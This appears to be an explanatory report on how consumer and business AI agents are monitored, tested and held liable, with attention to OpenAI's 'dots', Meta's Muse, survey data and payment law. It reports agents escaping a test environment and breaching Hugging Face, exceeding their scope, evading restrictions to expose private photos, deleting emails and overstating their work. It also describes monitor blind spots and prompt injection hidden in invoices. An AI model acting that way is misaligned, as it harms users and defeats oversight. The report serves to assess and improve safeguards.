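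OpenAI combines the two methods in a monitoring system it described on 29 October 2026. Lightweight classifiers look for suspicious patterns inside the model and send anything they flag for closer review. A random 5% of unflagged activity gets the same review, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. The company is still assessing whether the classifiers detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, according to Diario TI's Spanish-language report *OpenAI*.

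### The provider's monitor

OpenAI also monitors dots while they work for users. The monitor checks a dot's written reasoning and actions for signs that it is going beyond what the user intended, such as transferring sensitive data without authorisation or making destructive changes that nobody requested. A reviewer model checks certain actions before they run, but the monitor works alongside the agent and may react only after an action has gone through.

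The monitor can automatically pause or end a conversation when it detects a potentially serious problem. It also gives each problem a priority, and OpenAI's security team is alerted to those with the highest. That makes sense for an agent that is breaking into a server, but an $84 bill paid twice is unlikely to reach the team. The monitor may not even detect the second payment, because paying an electricity bill looks like what the user wanted, so the family still needs the bank's records to find it.

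What the owner learns depends on the product. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be asked to review the action before continuing, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In some products, users can read an explanation and look at what the agent did, but OpenAI's privacy commitments sometimes rule out a detailed explanation. Companies can also have alerts sent to their security teams. The system card doesn't say how OpenAI contacts an owner who is away from her phone when her dot is paused, or whether she hears about an alert that didn't lead to a pause.

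Alerting owners to every flag would be impractical. In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work, its monitor flagged 13.62% of Astra's tasks for less serious problems, such as overstated confidence, and 0.063% for serious ones. If household work had similar rates, an owner who gave her agent 50 tasks a week would get about seven minor warnings a week and a serious one about every seven months. A weekly summary of the minor flags would be easier to read than separate alerts and could show her that the agent often claims more than it has done.

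The monitor can also stop legitimate work. OpenAI warns that false alarms may affect long-running agent tasks, which are most of what dots do.

OpenAI acknowledges that the monitor can miss misbehaviour or react after the harm is done, and that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than Sol's did.

The published detection times come from OpenAI's research systems, not from dots. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September 2026, a model in training got onto the internet through a configuration error. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the recording of July's attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents had escaped from a closed test environment. In the replay, the new system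 raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape. In the original attack, the agents didn't breach Hugging Face's systems until more than 30 hours after that point. Diario TI points out that OpenAI ran the replay itself and that nobody has published an independent check. OpenAI also already knew what had happened, so the result is weak evidence of how quickly the system would detect a new kind of failure.

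### Measuring detection and repair

Most evaluations of agents only count failures. A tester could also plant failures in a simulated household, such as an outdated account number or a lock that doesn't respond, and measure how quickly the owner finds out and how much she can repair. The tester would know when each failure began, which people monitoring real agents don't.

Suppose an agent pays a dog walker $20 at nine every morning. On Monday, it starts sending the money to the wrong account. The monitor alerts the owner at noon on Thursday, and she stops the payments at six on Friday evening. The bank later recovers three of the five payments.

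| Measure | What the tester records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | From the first wrong payment until an alert reaches the owner | 3 days and 3 hours |
| Time to stop | From the alert until no more payments can go out | 30 hours |
| Loss before stopping | Money sent to the wrong account | $100 |
| Share of harm reversed | Recovered money divided by lost money | 60% |

Measuring detection and stopping times separately shows where to improve. A monitor that checked the account number against the dog walker's invoice could have caught the first payment. If the owner had responded on Thursday evening, she would have saved $20.

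The share of harm reversed can be misleading by itself. An agent that loses $1,000 and recovers $900 scores 90%, but leaves its owner worse off than one that loses $50 and recovers nothing. An evaluation should therefore also report the amount still missing, which is $40 for the dog walker's payments. It should count failures still undetected when the test ends, because leaving them out would make the average detection time look better than it is. It should also report the number of false alarms, as a test of confirmation does.

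Lost money is the easiest harm to count. For messages, the tester can record how many people received an incorrect message and how many got a correction before acting on it. For a door, the tester can record how many minutes it stayed unlocked while nobody was home. These results shouldn't be combined into one score, because recovering a duplicate payment doesn't make up for leaving the front door unlocked. In these tests too, the simulated owner should sometimes take hours to respond.

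## How consumer and company testing differ

A company that wants an agent to pay its invoices can first test it on copies of last year's invoices, with a simulated bank account and an accountant to check the results, while a family usually connects an agent to its real inbox on the first evening. But many companies don't do all the testing they could. The makers of company agents also tend to publish less about safety than the makers of consumer chatbots that can take actions.

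### What each side could do

| | A person at home | A company with enough staff |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what is acceptable | The provider sets defaults, and the owner adds whatever rules she thinks of | Managers write policies on spending, data and approvals |
| Who can test before use | The owner, informally | Employees, or specialists the company hires |
| Separate test accounts | Rare, since few people have a spare inbox full of realistic mail | A copy of the real systems with invented customers |
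| The agent's identity | Usually the owner's own login | An account of its own, with permissions for one job |
| Logs | Whatever the app shows | Records from each connected system, stored out of the agent's reach |
| Reviewers | The owner, and perhaps her partner | Employees trained to recognise a bad action |
| Response to an incident | The owner notices, disconnects the agent and calls the bank | A team on call follows a plan |

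Written policies make tests easier to build. If employees may spend up to $500 without approval, a tester can check that the agent buys a $480 printer and asks before buying a $520 one. A family has no such document, so the provider's defaults mostly determine what the agent may do without asking. OpenAI lets users write their own rules for dots and requires explicit consent for sensitive steps such as changing a password, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push*.

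The company that sets the defaults may also have different goals from the user. Lindsay Owens, a consumer protection expert, told CBS News that it can be hard to know whether a shopping agent is working for the shopper or the retailer. She pointed to Walmart's agent, Sparky, whose users have baskets almost 40% larger than people who browse normally. Sparky may not be the cause, because people with long shopping lists may be more likely to ask for help. A company could find out whether an agent increases spending by giving it to a random half of its buyers and comparing what the two halves spent, but one household makes too few purchases for that kind of test.

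A household can still run a small test with a second email address and a prepaid card. But the new inbox will be nearly empty, so an agent that behaves well there may not do so in a real one. Summer Yue's agent behaved well on a small inbox before it deleted emails from her real one.

Company products give administrators more control over permissions. OpenAI's workspace agents, which teams build and share, run within limits that the organisation sets (OpenAI, *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT*, 2026). Administrators decide which employees may create agents and which tools those agents may use (The Decoder, *OpenAI launches workspace agents*). Since May 2026, the person building an agent has also been able to restrict its actions within each app (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Enterprise Edu release notes*), so a firm could let an agent read its accounts but not pay from them. Consumer products offer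 some of this control too. Users can choose whether Muse only reads their email or also sends it (Meta, *Introducing Muse*, 2026).

An agent that uses its owner's login can get the owner banned from a website. The restaurant-booking service Resy has locked out users whose agents kept checking for tables, according to Hindustan Times' *The keys to your accounts*. It banned one New York investor after Instinct's agent contacted the site "hundreds of times every hour of the day" for him. If a company gives its agent a separate account, a website that objects to the agent is less likely to ban the company's employees.

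Websites often can't tell agents from people. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents, six of which explicitly imitate ordinary browser traffic. Only ChatGPT agent signed its requests cryptographically, so that websites could verify their source.

Consumer products don't always have worse logs. Meta says Muse shows its user a complete audit trail of what it has done and plans to do. For many company agents, Staufer and colleagues couldn't tell from public information whether a customer can monitor individual runs.

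A person still has to review the agent's log. Matt Fredrikson, founder of Gray Swan, told CBS News that he monitors his own agents closely with tools his company builds. He suggests that consumers ask the agent for a plain-language summary of how it did its work, but a summary can repeat the agent's mistakes. A company can train people to read the logs directly, then test each reviewer by hiding ten bad actions among a few hundred good ones and counting how many the reviewer finds.

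Stopping an agent can also be harder for a company. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents, but none for four that run autonomously, three of which were company platforms. Some company platforms only let customers stop all their agents at once, so a firm with a faulty invoice agent might have to shut down its customer-service agent as well.

### What companies actually do

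There is less evidence about company practice than about company products. The most detailed study is *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 20 teams and survey responses from 306 people who build agents, collected between April and November 2025. Its main results use the 86 responses about agents already in regular or pilot use. Every survey question was optional, so some percentages come from far fewer people.

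| Finding | Share | Number of answers or cases |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes ten steps or fewer before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey answers |
| It takes fewer than five | 47% | 60 survey answers |
| People check whether its output is correct | 74% | 31 survey answers |
| Another model checks it | 52% | 31 survey answers |
| Fixed rules check it | 42% | 31 survey answers |
| Its main users are the company's own employees | 52% | 67 survey answers |
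| The team has no benchmark, meaning a set of tasks with known answers | 75% | 20 interviews |
| The agent follows a workflow that people laid out in advance | 80% | 20 interviews |

The 74% represents 23 people. Even with a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%, and the 68% could be from about 56% to 79%. The sample wasn't random, because the researchers recruited through events linked to the University of California, Berkeley, and through their professional networks. Teams with embarrassing failures may also have been less willing to take part. Pan and colleagues present the results as evidence of how practitioners work rather than as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

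The 74% includes experts who helped design a test, employees who approve actions in daily use, and customers who notice a wrong answer, so it also doesn't mean that three-quarters of companies test an agent with people before release. An employee who approves actions all day may pay less attention over time, as the testers in Anthropic's approval experiment did.

Some of the interviewed teams were more careful. They had a second model score its confidence in each answer and send the doubtful ones to an expert, who also checked a random sample of the rest. This resembles the mixed method of spot checks that suits the owner of a personal agent, except that the company has an expert to do the checking.

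Benchmarks are expensive to build, so few teams had them. In regulated fields, teams found little public data and spent months collecting and labelling their own. Some failures also take a long time to appear. An agent that handles insurance approvals may seem to work well until a patient's treatment is delayed or the company loses money.

The teams mostly tried to limit the damage from failures rather than measure them precisely. One agent wrote bug reports for engineers but couldn't change the live system. Others had to pass automatic checks in a sandbox before their changes took effect, or had only the permissions of the employee using them. A household can similarly give an agent read-only access to its bank account, but it can't easily set up a comparable sandbox.

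The interviewed teams generally put quality and correctness ahead of security, although 69% of the surveyed agents retrieved confidential data. Some teams relied on restrictions such as read-only access for security, but these wouldn't prevent a leak like Shane Mac's.

A personal agent that sorts an inbox overnight would take more than ten steps within minutes, so it works with less supervision than most of these companies required in 2025. The study ended just as OpenClaw appeared, and companies may have loosened their limits since then. Even so, companies' use of similar agents doesn't show that a household's agent is safe, because many of those companies had an employee check the work every few steps.

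### What agent makers publish

A buyer who can't test an agent has to rely on the company's tests. Staufer and colleagues searched public documents up to the end of 2025 for 45 kinds of information about each of the 30 agents they studied. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. About a quarter responded, and only four companies sent substantive comments.

The paper found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four had their own system card: ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (The count is only two in one of the paper's case studies.) Most of the others had at best a system card for the underlying model.

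Agents made for companies had the largest gaps in public information about safety and social impact. On average, they had nothing public for 66% of the eight kinds of information, compared with 60% for agents that work mainly through a browser and 44% for chat products. The 66% figure may exaggerate how little business customers know, because a large customer can ask for test reports under a confidentiality agreement, though households and most small shops can't.

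Companies that sell to businesses often publish security certificates. HubSpot's Breeze, a platform where businesses build agents, holds SOC 2 certification, which involves an outside audit of how a company protects data. HubSpot also had a security firm try to break into the platform, but published neither the method nor the results. A certificate like this helps a buyer decide whether to trust HubSpot with customer records, but the buyer learns little from it about how often an agent would email the wrong customer.

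Muse and dots came out after the index's cut-off date, and their makers took different approaches at launch. OpenAI published an appendix to its system card on the day it introduced dots, giving failure rates and the number of runs for many tests. Some results were unflattering, such as how often dots exceeded their scope in longer chains of tasks.

In *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, Meta's account of the agent's design and testing, Sheasha (2026) reports that employees had used Muse since early 2026, AI agents had attacked it, and outside researchers in a private programme had looked for weaknesses. On launch day, Meta opened that programme to everyone, with rewards of up to $300,000, including up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user. The rewards give skilled people a reason to report a weakness instead of selling it, but the programme doesn't produce a failure rate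 because nobody counts the attacks that failed.

Sheasha concedes that letting Muse run unattended "didn't always work out as planned". Meta had delayed the release in April to make the product more secure, according to Arab News' *Meta launches Muse AI agent in US with app integration*, which cites Reuters. Employees were still reporting problems in the week of the launch. One said that an agent asked to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday party got around its restrictions and exposed someone's personal iCloud photos. Another praised Muse's help on a honeymoon.

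Staff trials like these have an advantage over a formal test because employees have family lives and holidays, as other consumers do, and try things that no test designer thought of. But employees of a technology company know more than most people about what can go wrong and whom to tell. Meta could have made the trial more informative by counting tasks as well as collecting complaints.

In October, Meta published a model card for Muse Wonder, a newer model it plans to bring to Muse. The card assesses the risks of cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, and people losing control of AI. Meta said a full report with additional safety evaluations would follow "soon", according to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026). These risks are serious, but a parent deciding whether to let Muse pay the piano teacher needs to know how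 often it makes mistaken payments.

Independent testing also tends to focus on companies and models. On 1 December, Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks, 12 of which it made with the chip company Nvidia to cover "enterprise AI risks" such as data protection and bias. Gray Swan pays for this testing itself, although it also does private work for AI developers. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the company keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, and reports results for each model. This allows fair comparisons between models, but a family chooses between products, and Muse and a dot give their models different tools, memory and rules.

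### Dots at home and at work

OpenAI sells the same agent to consumers and companies. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists budgeting among its tasks, alongside scheduling meetings and debugging computer systems. When OpenAI extended dots to more subscribers in December, it said a dot might catch an unexpected rise in the internet bill, or notice that a TV the family bought recently is now $300 cheaper and request a refund once the owner approves. The same announcement said dots are on by default for large organisations with ChatGPT Enterprise.

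The published testing is mostly about work. OpenAI designed its test of unwanted outcomes for ChatGPT Work, a workplace product, and then adapted it for dots. The simulated applications include messaging, email, project management and sales. Besides unauthorised purchases and leaks, the graders check for disrupted services and weakened security, which are major concerns for an IT department. For the reviewer model, OpenAI used records from its own employees' dots.

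The appendix on dots describes no tests of household bookkeeping or home devices. Three of its tests come close to household finance. One used attack emails designed to divert payments. In another, red-teamers posed as shopping sites, among other things. The third had 30 cases in which an edited record showed an agent spending money or entering an agreement without enough approval. All three check for unauthorised actions. An agent that recorded an $84 bill as $48 would pass them, because the owner had authorised it to record the bill.

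Some of the workplace evidence should carry over to the home. An instruction hidden in white text on an invoice works in much the same way in both settings, so an agent that resists it at work is more likely to resist it at home. Results on how well an agent judges what the user has allowed are less likely to carry over, because families leave so much of what they allow unwritten.

OpenAI could measure the difference by writing an office version and a home version of each task. In one such task, the agent would record a bill without paying it. In the office version, the bill would be a supplier's invoice, and the purchasing policy would be in a shared folder. In the home version, it would be an electricity bill, and the only guidance would be a text message from last month. If dots failed about equally often in both versions, owners would have better reason to rely on the office results.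 If they failed more often at home, the difference in failure rates would show how much the written policy had helped.

The model can also change after the test. By 19 November, dots could run on GPT-6.1 Terra as well as GPT-6 Astra, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (2026). The results in the September appendix are for Astra and may not hold for a dot that runs on Terra. Pan and colleagues found that companies sometimes keep an old model running because a new one breaks their agents. A company that builds its own agent can test the new model first and switch when it is ready, but a household gets the update when the provider releases it.

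Business customers also get different terms and tools. OpenAI doesn't train its models on their data by default, but people on personal plans have to opt out, according to Business Standard. According to OpenAI's *Introducing dots*, the company offers organisations specialist dots and is also bringing them to Microsoft Agent 365, Microsoft's system for managing a company's agents. Administrators of other OpenAI work products can use a plugin to review activity and manage permissions, according to OpenAI's *Introducing the Admin plugin for ChatGPT Work and Codex*. A simple version could help families, for example by letting one parent see which permissions the other had given.

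### When the provider monitors better than a small firm

A plumbing business with three employees has no security team, test systems or trained reviewers, so if it builds its own agent, it may have less protection than a family using Muse. Consumer products tend to have safeguards built in, whereas Staufer and colleagues found that platforms for building agents generally make them optional for the customer. On HubSpot's Breeze, approval is on by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without it.

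Central monitoring has an advantage against rare attacks. Suppose a new kind of fake invoice reaches one account in 10,000 each month. A single plumbing firm would see it about once every 830 years on average. A provider with a million accounts would see it 100 times a month, and after the first few cases it could block the invoice for everyone. The provider can also afford specialists that no small firm could. Sheasha describes separate models and classifiers that inspect the inputs and outputs of Muse's main model and run outside the part of the computer that the agent controls.

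But a provider knows less about each customer. The firm's bookkeeper knows that the usual supplier charges $300 a month and would question a bill for $900, but the bill may look normal to the provider. The provider's mistakes also spread further, because a gap in its monitoring affects every customer. Switching products may not help much, since almost all of the 30 agents in the index run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families.

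A small firm is probably best off buying an agent that the provider monitors and continuing to check its bank statements itself. A large company can do both and add its own tests. It is worse off than a household only if it and the provider each assume the other will do the testing.

### Who pays for a mistake

In the United States, the owner will often bear the loss. Douglas J. Wood, a media and technology attorney, told CBS News that giving an agent a credit card makes it an authorised user. If the agent overspends, the card issuer will argue that the owner authorised the tool, and the owner can't sue the software.

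Wood is only one lawyer, but the federal rules on electronic transfers mostly support him. Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, limits what a consumer can lose to unauthorised transfers. If a thief steals a debit card and the owner tells the bank within two business days of finding out, she loses at most $50. The limit doesn't cover transfers by someone she gave the card or login to. Under the official commentary, she is fully liable for that person's transfers, even those that exceed the authority she gave, until she tells the bank that the person may no longer make them.

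The rule was written for relatives and colleagues, not software. Still, an owner would struggle to get a refund if her agent made a mistake or exceeded its scope. A court could treat the agent as a person she had authorised or as a tool she was using, and she would probably lose either way. The outcome is less clear if someone manipulates the agent. If a thief hides an instruction in an invoice and the agent pays him, the owner never gave the thief anything, but the agent made the payment with a login she had given it. The wording of the rule doesn't settle which fact matters more.

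An owner who disconnects a faulty agent should also tell the bank in writing that the agent may no longer make transfers. Under the exception for notice, her liability for later transfers may depend on having done so.

A company often starts with less legal protection for its transfers than a household does. Regulation E covers only accounts that people hold for personal, family or household purposes. A company's transfers mostly fall under state versions of Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code. If the company and its bank have agreed on a reasonable security procedure, and the bank follows it in good faith, the company usually has to accept the payment as its own. A company makes up for this, if at all, by negotiating with its bank, its insurer and the maker of the agent, which a small business such as a three-person plumbing firm has little power to do.

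The United Kingdom's Payment Services Regulations 2017 make a similar distinction but put more of the burden of proof on the bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, though the customer may have to bear the first £35. She bears the whole loss if she was grossly negligent with her security details. A record that somebody used her login isn't necessarily enough to prove that she authorised the payment. A bank could still argue that she consented by connecting the agent, or that giving it her password was grossly negligent.

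The British rules deal more directly with the common mistake of sending money to an old account. If an agent enters an account number the plumber no longer uses, the bank isn't liable for making the payment. It must make reasonable efforts to recover the money, but the family may still lose it.

Private protection covers some of the gap. According to Meta, Muse can pay through Link, a wallet from the payment company Stripe. Link covers damaged or lost items, price drops and returns on eligible purchases, Meta says. That could help someone whose agent bought the wrong swimsuit, but those categories don't obviously include a transfer to the wrong plumber or a restaurant's no-show fee.

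Official standards so far deal mainly with how organisations manage agents. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for limiting what organisations' agents can access and making particular people accountable for them. In February, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology began an initiative on agent standards that includes work on security and agent identification. Better identification could help in a dispute by letting a bank establish whether the agent or its owner made the payment. A standard for consumer products could go further and require each maker to publish how often its agent makes unwanted payments, along with the number of test runs and the model version tested.
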